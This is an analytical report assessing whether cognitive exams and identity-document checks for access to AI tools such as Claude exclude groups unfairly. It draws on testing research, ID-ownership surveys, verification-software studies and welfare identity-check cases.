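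Exposure to the tested material matters within a country too. In *Racial equality in intelligence*, Fagan and Holland (2007) gave Black and white Americans problems typical of IQ tests. Some required specific prior knowledge, while others required only information equally available to both groups or just learned by the participants. The Schubert Center for Child Studies' *A Theory of Intelligence as Processing* (2008) describes this research and an earlier 2002 study, which together involved 620 white and 305 Black college students. On sayings that required specific knowledge, white students answered 65% correctly and Black students 48%. On sayings that required only general knowledge, white students answered 72% correctly and Black students 80%. Fagan and Holland concluded that cultural differences in the provision of information account for racial differences in IQ.

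That conclusion is broad for a study of college students, and the two sets of sayings may have differed in how much reasoning they required as well as in how much knowledge. Fagan and Holland also found that, among Black and white students with equal scores on the specific questions, the Black students did better on the general ones. They took this as further evidence of bias, but it adds little. When two groups differ on one test but not on another that correlates with it, matching people on the first test will produce a gap on the second, whatever caused the original difference.

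Still, the experiments suggest that an exam on material everyone has just studied would produce a smaller gap than an exam on what people already know. The *AI Driver's Licence* proposal includes study, which counts in its favour, but a salaried engineer can find the required 5 to 12 hours more easily than someone with two jobs and a child. Sternberg (2017), in *Context sensitive cognitive and educational testing*, is more optimistic about redesign and argues that tests that take account of people's backgrounds, such as through projects or practical tasks, can both predict better and narrow group differences.

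Doctors who use short cognitive tests to screen for dementia have faced a similar problem for decades. *Population-Based Norms for the Mini-Mental State Examination by Age and Educational Level* (Crum et al., 1993) reported results from 18,056 American adults on a 30-point test of memory, orientation and language. The median score was 29 among people with at least nine years of schooling, 26 among those with five to eight years, and 22 among those with four or fewer. Doctors commonly treat a score of 23 or below as a sign of possible dementia. At least half of the least-schooled adults scored that low, and most of them were presumably healthy.

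Some cognitive screening tests adjust for education. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, for example, adds a point for people with 12 years of schooling or less. This makes sense when a doctor wants to know whether a patient has declined, because schooling helps to estimate the patient's earlier level. But if an AI exam is meant to show whether someone can spot a chatbot's mistakes, the adjustment would raise that person's score without improving their ability to do so.

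### Whether scores predict equally well

Studies usually find that American college tests tend to overpredict Black students' grades, meaning that Black students on average get somewhat lower college grades than other students with the same score. Warne and colleagues conclude that using a single prediction formula for everyone benefits Black applicants, because a formula based only on Black students would predict lower grades for them.

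Measurement error alone can produce some of this overprediction. A score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between the score and the group average. Suppose one group averages 0 and the other −0.5 standard deviations, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability. Among people who score 0, expected ability is 0 in the higher group and −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1 in the lower. The lower group will then do slightly worse than its scores predict, even if the test measures ability the same way in both groups.

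Students' high schools may matter as well. Mbekeani and Koretz point out in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that the usual studies don't separate the effects of students from the effects of schools. Black and Hispanic students may seem to fall short of their predicted grades partly because they attended high schools whose graduates of every race do worse at college than their scores predict.

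Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of test bias research in preemployment testing*, questioned the usual finding. They simulated almost 16 billion samples of test scores and argued that Cleary's method tends to miss real differences in slope and to find differences in intercept where there may be none. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students. Allowing each group its own intercept explained only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in first-year grades, and allowing each group its own slope explained 0.1 to 1.3 points more. Their data again showed overprediction for Black and Hispanic students, along with underprediction for women. The study used records from the College Board, which owns the SAT and employed both researchers.

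The dispute then moved to whether an average across colleges is a good guide to any one of them. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential prediction generalization in college admissions testing*, used the same data and found that the bias varied between colleges even after they allowed for statistical artefacts. In their later paper, Aguinis and Culpepper compared models for 247 sets of Black and white students and 264 sets of Latino and white students. In every set, the model with both slope and intercept differences fitted best. However, their measure of fit shows only that the extra terms are worth including, which can be true even when their effects are small. *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, a thesis from the University of Minnesota, presents four studies as refuting Aguinis and his co-authors.

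In hiring, even the direction of the bias is uncertain for some groups. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that ability tests often underpredict how well Hispanic applicants will perform, using samples with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 white people. In 2023, Berry challenged that conclusion with Sackett and Zhang. They analysed 119 studies of another aptitude test and found overprediction, although the result depended on how they corrected the data.

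For Black and white students at American colleges, the average bias is probably small and toward overprediction, but an individual college may differ. An AI company could infer little from this about its own exam, which would test different people on different material. It would have to run Cleary's regression on its own results, which requires an outcome for the scores to predict.

### What a pass mark does to a gap

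A condition of access reduces a test score to a pass or a fail, whereas a university can weigh the score against other evidence. If scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart, the pass mark determines how unequal the groups' pass rates are.

| Pass mark, relative to the higher group's average | Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Pass-rate ratio | Refusal-rate ratio |
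|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 98% | 93% | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 1.1 |

The people and the questions are the same in every row. Raising the pass mark from one standard deviation below the average to the average makes a test that satisfied the four-fifths rule clearly break it. A low mark refuses fewer people in both groups, but the people it refuses come disproportionately from the lower-scoring group.

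*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that even when a test is fair in the sense of measurement invariance, a pass mark tends to refuse qualified people more often in the group with the lower average. The invented example below shows why, using a test that gives everyone at the same level the same chance of passing, whatever their group.

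| True level | Chance of passing | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the standard | 100% | 60 | 30 |
| Just above it | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Just below it | 40% | 15 | 20 |
| Far below it | 0% | 5 | 20 |

Group A has 80 qualified people, of whom 72 pass, so the test wrongly refuses 10%. Group B has 60, of whom 48 pass, so it wrongly refuses 20%. The rates differ because more of B's qualified people are close to the pass mark, where luck decides who passes. Luck also helps some unqualified people pass, and the test lets in 30% of them in A but only 20% in B. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects and generalises the original result. An access test should let people near the pass mark retake it or show in some other way that they are qualified, because false refusals are concentrated there.

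### What a test for AI access would have to predict

Refusing people who fail a cognitive test makes sense only if they would have done more harm with the tool than people who pass. Similarly, US employment law has required employers since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) to show that a test with a disparate impact relates to the job.

Hiring is the best-studied case, and even there ability tests predict less than psychologists long believed. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. Researchers can measure performance only among people an employer has hired. If the employer hired only high scorers, their scores vary little and the correlation looks too weak, so researchers adjust it upwards.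 Sackett and his colleagues found that earlier reviews had made this adjustment too large for many studies of existing employees. Critics think the revision goes too far. Oh and colleagues, quoted by Aguinis and Culpepper, doubt that such employees were an unselected group unless employers had hired them at random.

The revision lowers the share of variation explained from 26% to about 10%. It also changes the ranking of methods. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, are now estimated at 0.42, above ability tests. The gap between Black and white applicants averages about 0.8 standard deviations on ability tests and about 0.2 on structured interviews. With a pass mark at the white average, roughly 21% of Black applicants would pass an ability test and 42% would pass a structured interview. An employer might therefore find a method that predicts better and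 excludes fewer people.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study for AI, relating scores on an entrance test to what people later did with a tool. It is also unclear what the test should predict. Selecting for ability is a strange way to stop misuse. An exam in biology or computer security would admit the people who know enough to do serious damage, and it would not reveal what they intend to do.

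Suppose that people who would misuse a tool score half a standard deviation lower than everyone else, an assumption that favors the test. If 100 of 100,000 applicants are would-be misusers and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average of the rest, the test stops 31 misusers and admits 69. It also refuses about 15,900 harmless people, more than 500 for each misuser it stops. If the exam is online and unsupervised, some of the 31 would probably get in too by asking another AI model for the answers.

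A test meant to protect users looks more promising because it could measure a relevant skill, such as noticing when a chatbot invents a fact. But people who know about AI may not use it wisely. *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026) reports a study in which 246 people used AI to solve problems from the US law school admission test. Participants overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. An exam on AI knowledge might therefore admit some of the most overconfident users.

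A company could check whether a cognitive test predicts misuse before using it to refuse anyone. It would give the test to new users, admit them all, and later compare their scores with whether they misused the tool, separately for each group. It would need to examine its measure of misuse as carefully as the test. If moderators flag the accounts of second-language speakers more readily, a test that disadvantages those speakers will seem to predict misuse.

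### CAPTCHAs and the accessibility standard

Many websites already use a cognitive test, the CAPTCHA, to tell people from programs. It is a puzzle such as reading distorted letters or picking out traffic lights. In *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) collected answers to more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs and found that non-native English speakers were generally slower, and less accurate on puzzles built around English. Blind people often depend on audio versions, which are harder. In *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, Bigham and Cavender (2009) tested 89 blind users, whose first answers were right only 43% of the time.

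Programs have become better than people at many CAPTCHA puzzles. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) compares the results of 1,400 people on several types of puzzle with published results for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while bots took less than a second and were right almost always. Such a check still burdens disabled people as much as before but gives much less protection. An access exam could likewise become easier for AI models than for people, since the models improve every few months.

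The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2023, restrict such puzzles at login. The consortium defines a "cognitive function test" as a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Examples are recalling a password, copying out characters, spelling correctly, doing a calculation and solving a puzzle. At level AA, the level that most accessibility laws and policies adopt, no step of a login may depend on a test like this unless the site also does one of the following:

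- offers another way to log in that involves no such test;
- provides help in completing it, for instance by letting a password manager fill in the field;
- asks the user only to recognise objects; or
- asks the user only to identify something non-textual that they supplied themselves, such as their own photograph.

The exception for object recognition is a compromise, because it permits tests in which users identify traffic lights. The stricter level AAA removes this exception and the one for personal content.

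This rule covers logging in, not eligibility, so it probably wouldn't apply to an exam that people take once to qualify for an AI tool. The reason behind the rule still applies. Someone with a memory impairment may be entitled to an account but unable to transcribe six characters, just as someone with dyslexia may understand an AI tool's risks but run out of time on a written exam about them. Test developers have been moving in the same direction as the web consortium. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, describes how the American testing standards dropped their separate chapters on disabled people and people from other language backgrounds, and made access for everyone part of test design from the start.

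### Voter literacy tests

The best-known use of a cognitive test to control access is the American voter literacy test. From 1890 onwards, several southern states required voters to read, write or interpret a passage of law. According to *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), more than two-thirds of Black adults in these states were illiterate when the states began to adopt the tests, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. The requirements did not mention race, but they would have excluded a much larger share of Black adults even if officials had marked every answer fairly.

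Officials then made the racial disparity larger. Registrars chose the passages and judged the answers, and the Court's opinion describes a white applicant in Louisiana who satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". A registrar in Mississippi asked Black applicants to explain a provision about the interest rate on the Chickasaw School Fund. Grandfather clauses exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before Black men could, so many white people who might have failed did not have to take a test. Louisiana adopted a literacy test, a property alternative and a grandfather clause together in 1898, and the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 to about 5,000 within four years. That drop reflects the combined effect of all three measures, so it does not show how much the literacy test contributed.

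Most of the discrimination in voter literacy tests was disparate treatment, which an AI company would not be practising if it set an exam for safety reasons. Having a computer mark everyone's multiple-choice answers would also remove the discretion that registrars had. But in *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), a North Carolina county asked to bring back its literacy test and promised to administer it impartially, and the Supreme Court refused. The county had for years given Black children inferior, segregated schools, and even an impartial test would penalise them for it as adults. Congress suspended literacy tests nationwide in 1970 and made the ban permanent in 1975.

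The county was responsible for both the schools and the test, whereas an AI company is responsible only for its exam. This weakens the complaint against the company, but a person who fails the exam is still denied access.

### The demographic objection

Philosophers have considered whether a fair and accurate test of political knowledge could justify unequal votes. David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know most, gives the best-known argument against it in *Democratic Authority* (2008). It is called the demographic objection, and it has roughly three premises:

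1. Any realistic test of competence would admit a larger share of already advantaged groups.
2. The people who passed might therefore share biases or blind spots that come with their social position.
3. These could do enough damage to cancel out the benefit of their greater knowledge.

Estlund does not claim to know that this would happen. He thinks a system of rule is legitimate only if it is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that this one fails that standard because it is reasonable to suspect that the educated have such defects, even if nobody can identify them.

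Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016) and replies to the objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). He grants the first premise, that white people, men and the well-off in the United States do better on average on tests of basic political knowledge. He thinks the gap is a symptom of injustice elsewhere, such as in schools, and that the remedy is to fix those injustices rather than to let uninformed people vote.

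Brennan disputes the second premise by citing evidence that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, not for their own group. This is only a partial answer, because well-meaning voters can still be ignorant of problems they have never had. He adds that badly informed voters are poorly placed to protect their own interests, since they may not know which party's policies would help them.

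He answers the third premise by changing the design. Everyone would vote, take a short quiz and state their age, income, race and so on. Statisticians would then estimate what the whole population, with its actual demographic make-up, would have chosen if it had been fully informed. This would correct for any trait the survey recorded. Estlund could reply that he was worried about defects nobody knows to record, and his argument seems stronger on this point.

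Only the first premise applies directly to AI tools, and the evidence on schooling and language supports it. The other two concern what voters do to everyone else. Access to a chatbot doesn't give a person power to govern those who failed the exam, so a chatbot exam needs less justification in this respect than a voting exam. A driving or medical licence is a closer comparison. Few people think a state should abolish medical exams because some groups pass less often, but those exams test knowledge that doctors need to avoid harming patients. Supporters of an AI exam would have to show that it similarly tests knowledge users need to avoid causing harm.

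Brennan's replies are also weaker when applied to AI tools. The people who pass the test may be public-spirited, but they will not check a refused tenant's lease or help her daughter with homework. A statistical estimate of what she would have asked cannot replace the answer. Brennan also stresses that a single vote almost never changes an election, so losing it makes little practical difference to a person, but a tool that helps someone learn or earn is worth something every time she uses it. If she failed the test because of poor schooling, the refusal also takes away one way she might have made up for it.

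## How to judge a demand for identity documents

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users of Claude for a passport or driving licence. To pass such a check, a user needs a document of the right type, in good condition, and a suitable device. Software then has to read the document correctly, and if it doesn't, the user needs a second chance. If any of these conditions isn't met, the user loses access, so an assessor should consider each in order and ask who cannot meet it.

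### What Claude's check demands

Anthropic may request identity documents when a user opens certain capabilities, during what it calls "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Few users could predict from this whether they will be asked. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a more specific purpose. According to SC Media, Anthropic introduced the document scan as part of an appeals process for accounts that it has flagged but not banned. The scan is an improvement for users who would otherwise have lost their accounts, but a new burden for those whom Anthropic flagged by mistake and would otherwise have left alone. An assessor therefore needs to know what Anthropic did with flagged accounts before it introduced the scan.

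PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* notes that the policy changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. Anthropic has since added a check for organisations, in which a representative supplies the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own ID. An employee with a company account may never have to show a document because a colleague has already done so, but a freelancer has no colleague to do this for them.

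| | What Anthropic asks for | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Passport, driving licence, state or provincial ID card, national identity card | Student cards, employee badges, library cards, bank cards |
| Form | The original physical document, with a photo | Photocopies, screenshots, scans, digital licences, temporary paper IDs |
| Condition | Legible, undamaged, unexpired | A document that fails any of these |
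| Device | A phone with a camera | A computer's webcam, which is no longer on the list |

The device rule has become stricter. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of the help page, shows that a webcam was enough at first. Anthropic still allowed one in August 2026. A person with a laptop and a basic phone who could have passed in August may therefore fail in November.

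*Who Lacks ID and Proof of Citizenship in California Today?* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2026) calls a voter ID law comprehensive if it accepts many kinds of document, and flexible if it offers an alternative to people who have none of them. These terms are also useful for describing ID checks on AI tools. Claude's check is fairly comprehensive, because it takes documents from most countries and Anthropic does not list a matching address among its requirements. It is much less flexible, because a person with no accepted document can only fill in a help form and wait for a reply.

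### People with no current document

More than 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, down from just over 1 billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. Claude is closed to children, so the relevant figure is below 400 million. Most of these adults live in poor countries. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, and in nine countries fewer than 70% do.

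Worldwide averages for ID ownership hide gaps between men and women in particular countries. Men are significantly more likely than women to hold an ID in 12 developing economies, and in Niger the gap is about 20 percentage points. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* counts nine countries with a gap of more than five points, eight of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In those countries, a document check would disadvantage women even if the software never made a mistake.

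How many of these people would otherwise use Claude is a separate question. About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, so many of them probably also lack a phone. Adding the number of people without ID to the number without a phone would count these people twice. It would also blame the AI company for an exclusion that began when they couldn't buy a SIM card.

In the United States, far more people lack a current driving licence than lack all forms of photo ID. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2024) surveyed 2,386 adult citizens in autumn 2023. Almost 21 million citizens, just under 9%, had no current licence, but only about 2.6 million, just over 1%, had no government photo ID. The Californian survey, of 1,561 adult citizens in late 2025, gives newer figures for one state. The table shows the share of each group with no licence, current or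 expired.

| Group | United States, 2023 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 14% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13% | 19% |
| White | 5% | 3% |
| Income under $30,000 | 23% | 34% |
| Disabled | 20% | 22% |
| Not disabled | 6% | 8% |

Young adults are less likely than older adults to have a licence. In California, 35% of people aged 18 to 24 had none, compared with about 8% of everyone older. Among adults under 30 nationwide, 30% of Black people had no licence, compared with 5% of white people.

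These gaps would apply to a check that accepted only licences, but Claude's also accepts passports and state ID cards. In California, 7% of Asian and Pacific Islander residents have no passport, compared with 19% of white, 26% of Hispanic and 53% of Black residents. The share of a group lacking both a licence and a passport cannot exceed the smaller of the shares lacking each one, so it is at most 7% for Asian and Pacific Islander Californians, 3% for white Californians and 18% for Black Californians. State ID cards reduce these shares further, but the survey does not report the share of each racial group that lacks all three documents, which an assessor of Claude's check would want to know.

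Among Californian citizens as a whole, about 2.6% have neither a licence nor a state ID card. Of these, 29% have a current passport that they could find quickly, which leaves an estimated 1.8%, or some 450,000 people. The true figure for Claude is a little higher because some people's only documents have expired.

Both surveys leave out noncitizens. Many immigrants have a foreign passport, but those who don't may find it hard to get any other accepted document, so the surveys probably understate the problem for Hispanic and Asian residents.

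### Expired, temporary and digital documents

Nearly 15 million adult US citizens have no driver's licence and almost 21 million have no current one, so about 6 million hold only an expired licence. Many could use a passport instead, but for those who can't, renewal takes time and money. A new Californian licence costs $36 to $45, which two in ten Californians would find difficult to pay. Processing takes two weeks online or four by post, and the temporary paper ID issued in the meantime does not satisfy Claude's check.

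Temporary paper is probably easier to forge than a plastic card, a screenshot is easier still, and an expired card may be one its owner has thrown away, so there are reasons to refuse all three. Refusing digital licences is harder to explain. Issuers can sign them cryptographically, which makes them more difficult to fake than a photograph of a plastic card, although a check has to be able to read the signature. The refusal probably shuts out few people today, since most people with a digital licence also have the card. It would matter more if governments began issuing IDs only in digital form.

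### Documents that do not fit their holder

Some people, including many transgender people, have valid documents that describe them wrongly. Of the nearly 28,000 respondents to the 2015 US Transgender Survey, 11% said that all their IDs showed the name and gender they preferred, and 68% said that none did. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all transgender Americans, but the problem is clearly widespread. Correcting the gender on a passport has since become harder, because in November 2025 the Supreme Court let the State Department issue passports that show only the holder's sex at birth while a legal challenge continued.

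Anthropic does not mention matching names or sex markers among its requirements or its reasons for failure, so a transgender woman with an old passport may pass. But she could have trouble if the software compares her current face with a photograph taken before her transition, if the name differs from the one on her payment card, or if a human reviewer suspects that the passport is borrowed. Even if she passes without trouble, she has to reveal a former name to a company that did not know it, which a pass rate would not show.

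People who change their name when they marry could face a similar problem, but it is small for photo ID. Of the 28.6 million Americans whose current licence has an outdated name or address, only 3% to 4%, about a million people, have the wrong name. The difference between the sexes is much larger for the documents needed to get a licence. In California, 11% of women and under 1% of men have proof of citizenship only in an old name, which can make it harder to replace a lost ID.

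Refugees often cannot supply the listed documents. Someone who has fled a government cannot safely ask its embassy to renew a passport, and doing so may damage an asylum claim. Countries that have joined the 1951 Refugee Convention issue travel documents to recognised refugees, and these seem to qualify as government photo ID, although Anthropic does not name them. An asylum seeker awaiting a decision may have only a temporary paper permit. In some countries, such as Malaysia, refugees' main identity card comes from the UN refugee agency, which is not a government.

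Stateless people, whom no country recognises as its citizens, have no national passport. The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million of them and believes the true number is much higher. They are too few to noticeably change any AI company's overall pass rate, so an assessor will find the problem only by checking whether the list of accepted documents includes any that stateless people can get.

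Submitting a valid passport can also lead to the loss of an account. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The evidence is users' own posts, and Anthropic had not commented on the cause. Its published policy restricts access by location and does not mention citizenship, and some holders of Chinese passports have passed verification. If the users are right, software treated proof of nationality as evidence of where someone lives. That mistake harms emigrants, including those who left because they opposed the government that issued their passport.

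### People who decide not to show a document

Others have a valid passport but stop using Claude when asked to show it. They include immigrants and dissidents who fear that a government will request the records, and may include transgender teenagers who have just turned 18 and fear that a parent will find out. These people care who can see the document and for how long. Persona, the company that runs the check, holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them.

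The help page's wording has become less reassuring on two points. Until at least August 2026, the page listed Persona as the only outside company involved and included a promise that it would delete the data within set limits. The November version refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural and leaves retention to the privacy policy. The changes may be merely editorial, but a person deciding whether to upload a passport can judge only by the wording.

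No one knows how many people give up because they fear what will happen to their documents. A company could get a rough idea by showing a random half of users a clearer promise of deletion while keeping the check itself the same. If a larger share of those users completed the check, the difference would be a minimum estimate of the share who had been deterred by fear.

### Whether the software reads the document

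Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the best test of complete document checks in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. With the US General Services Administration, they recruited 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products. Every participant was genuine, so every refusal was an error. Four products refused between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants, and the fifth refused 53.1%.

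The refusals could come from any stage, including capturing the image, reading the document and comparing the faces. One product refused Black participants and those with the darkest skin more often than chance would explain. Another refused Asian and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. The researchers found no significant differences between groups for the product with a 10.5% refusal rate and called it equitable.

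Fatima and her colleagues called a product equitable if every group's refusal rate fell within a set range around the average. For this product, that range was 6% to 15%, so it could refuse one group at 7% and another at 14%, twice as often, and still count as equitable. The study also left out people who gave up partway for technical or personal reasons, and they may have been those who had the most trouble. The products appear under code names, so none of the results can be attributed to Persona.

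The software that checks identity documents is itself a weak point. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on genuine IDs from Maryland and California and on forgeries. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system met the target for catching forgeries, a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both. A company that buys stricter software will let in fewer forgers but shut out more honest users.

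An earlier test of 12 systems found that accuracy depended on which US state had issued the ID and which phone took the picture. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and that the US government's digital identity guidelines now include this advice. If software has trouble with some American licences, it may well have more trouble with identity cards from a small country whose documents it has seldom processed. Cheap phones add to the difficulty, so the same person may face both disadvantages. An assessor should ask the vendor for refusal rates by issuing country and by type of phone, since neither requires guessing a user's race.

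### Second attempts and appeals

Anthropic gives users several attempts and says that most failures are resolved by retaking the photo in better light or using another ID. Retries mostly help people whose failure was bad luck, rather than those whose document or device the software cannot handle. Attempts are not independent when the user has the same scratched licence and the same old phone each time. If they were, a product that wrongly refused 10.5% of people at the first try would refuse about 0.1% after three, and the one that refused 53.1% would still refuse 15%. Because retries help some users more than others, the gap between groups may grow, in relative terms, as the total number of refusals falls.

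People who use up their attempts can write to Anthropic through a help form, while banned users have a separate appeal form. From June until at least August 2026, Anthropic told banned users they had to log in to reach the appeal form, but it has since dropped that instruction. It has also shortened its explanation of why accounts get banned after verification. The earlier list included creating an account in an unsupported location and being under 18. The current version mentions only "a variety of reasons", including repeated violations of the rules, so an innocent user has less to respond to.

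Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal for every 29 bans, and roughly 11% of appeals succeeded. These figures cover all bans, most of which probably have nothing to do with identity checks. They also do not show that the bans nobody appealed were correct. Spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal, but so do people who write poor English and expect no answer. Separate figures for identity checks, by country and type of document, would show whether the appeals process reaches the people the software wrongly rejects most often.

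### What happened when benefits depended on identity checks

Governments have used identity checks on far more people and with more at stake. The strongest evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. The state began to require a fingerprint scan at the shop, matched to Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar arranged with the government to introduce the requirement earlier in randomly chosen areas, in an experiment covering about 15 million people.

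On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. It made collection slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. A dishonest shopkeeper could still hand over too little grain, because a fingerprint only proves who came to the shop.

The state then used the scanners' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and cut deliveries accordingly. Corruption fell, but households also received less. Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. This second stage was not randomised, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, object that the stage was also short-lived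 and does not change their verdict of "pain without gain". They and Muralidharan and his colleagues agree that people entitled to grain went without, and differ largely on how much weight a brief success deserves.

Biometric checks do not always have this result. In Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, the same researchers found that payments by biometric smartcard reduced theft from a public works programme without reducing access to it. One important difference was that officials there kept paying people who had no card. In a review of the two cases, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among five recommendations. The equivalent for an AI company would be to let a user keep basic access while a failed check is sorted out.

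The case for identity checks is strongest in American unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, criminals claimed benefits in other people's names, and the US Government Accountability Office estimates fraud in the programme at $100 billion to $135 billion. Many states hired ID.me, a private company that compares an ID with a selfie and refers people who fail the comparison to a video call. California's employment department credited the new checks with stopping more than $125 billion in attempted fraud. That figure is probably too high, because honest claimants who abandon the check look the same in the records as thieves who do.

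Honest claimants mainly faced delays. Two House committees reported in 2022 that waits for a video call had exceeded four hours in 14 states, although ID.me had told the public that they were much shorter. California officials froze more than a million claims around New Year 2021 and asked the claimants to prove their identity. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that over half of those claims were legitimate. These figures don't compare groups, but a wait of several hours is worse for someone who shares a phone or pays for data by the minute.

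In Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the case for checks is weaker. *Remote Identity Proofing*, by CBPP, a think tank that campaigns for such people, reports that about half the states used identity proofing, which means establishing online that someone is a particular real person. Ten states required it for online applications, while people applying on paper only had to sign under penalty of perjury. Many online checks ask questions drawn from a credit file, which immigrants and young people may not have. Those who fail may have to telephone the credit company and then prove their identity in person. The paper explains how these checks exclude people but does not count how many they stop.

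Its analysis of fraud is more useful for AI. An identity check stops only applicants who pretend to be someone else, not those who lie about their income under their own names. Impersonators have less to gain from Medicaid than from unemployment insurance, because Medicaid pays for treatment instead of giving people cash.

The same distinction applies to Claude. A document check can stop a child who claims to be 30, or a banned user who returns under a new email address. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, so making bans last could be valuable. The check may deter an adult with a clean record and a real passport who plans to misuse the model, but it does little else to stop him. It also doesn't stop someone who pays a stranger to take the selfie. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the misuse that Anthropic detects comes from returning users and false identities.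 If that share is small, the check can offer little protection to weigh against its refusals.

### How an AI account differs from a benefit

Losing access to Claude is rarely as serious as losing help with food or rent. A person refused by Anthropic can usually turn to ChatGPT, Gemini or a model on her own computer, whereas a family in Jharkhand had no other source of subsidised grain. The same refusal rate is therefore easier to accept for an AI tool than for a welfare programme.

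The argument depends on competitors not asking for the same thing. If every major provider demanded an unexpired physical photo ID, the same people would be refused everywhere. OpenAI already checks the identity of some organisations. The most capable tools also have the poorest substitutes, and companies are most inclined to require identity checks for those tools.

AI users have fewer procedural protections than welfare recipients. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American officials have had to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before cutting off their payments. The US Constitution places no such duty on a private company. European users have somewhat more protection, because the EU's Digital Services Act regulates how some features of Claude handle complaints. The user in Georgia who lost his account after showing a Russian passport received a letter saying that automated systems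 had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them. Meduza notes that the letter did not say what he had violated.

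## How to judge face checks and age estimates

Document checks often end with a selfie, and some age checks require only a selfie. Software can use the selfie in three ways. Face matching compares it with the photo on a document. Liveness detection looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printout, a mask or a video. Age estimation predicts how old the person is and needs no document. A company can also estimate age without a photo, from how someone uses an account, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

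An assessor needs separate evidence for each of these three techniques, because a product can be good at one and poor at another. People confuse them because one vendor may sell all three and run them on the same selfie.

### What the threshold does

Each technique produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores pass.

| Technique | Score | False refusal | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
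| Face matching | How alike two faces are | A woman does not match her own passport | An impostor matches someone else's passport |
| Liveness detection | How likely it is that the person is really there | A live person counts as a fake | A mask or video counts as a live person |
| Age estimation | An age, or a probability of being under 18 | An adult counts as a minor | A minor counts as an adult |

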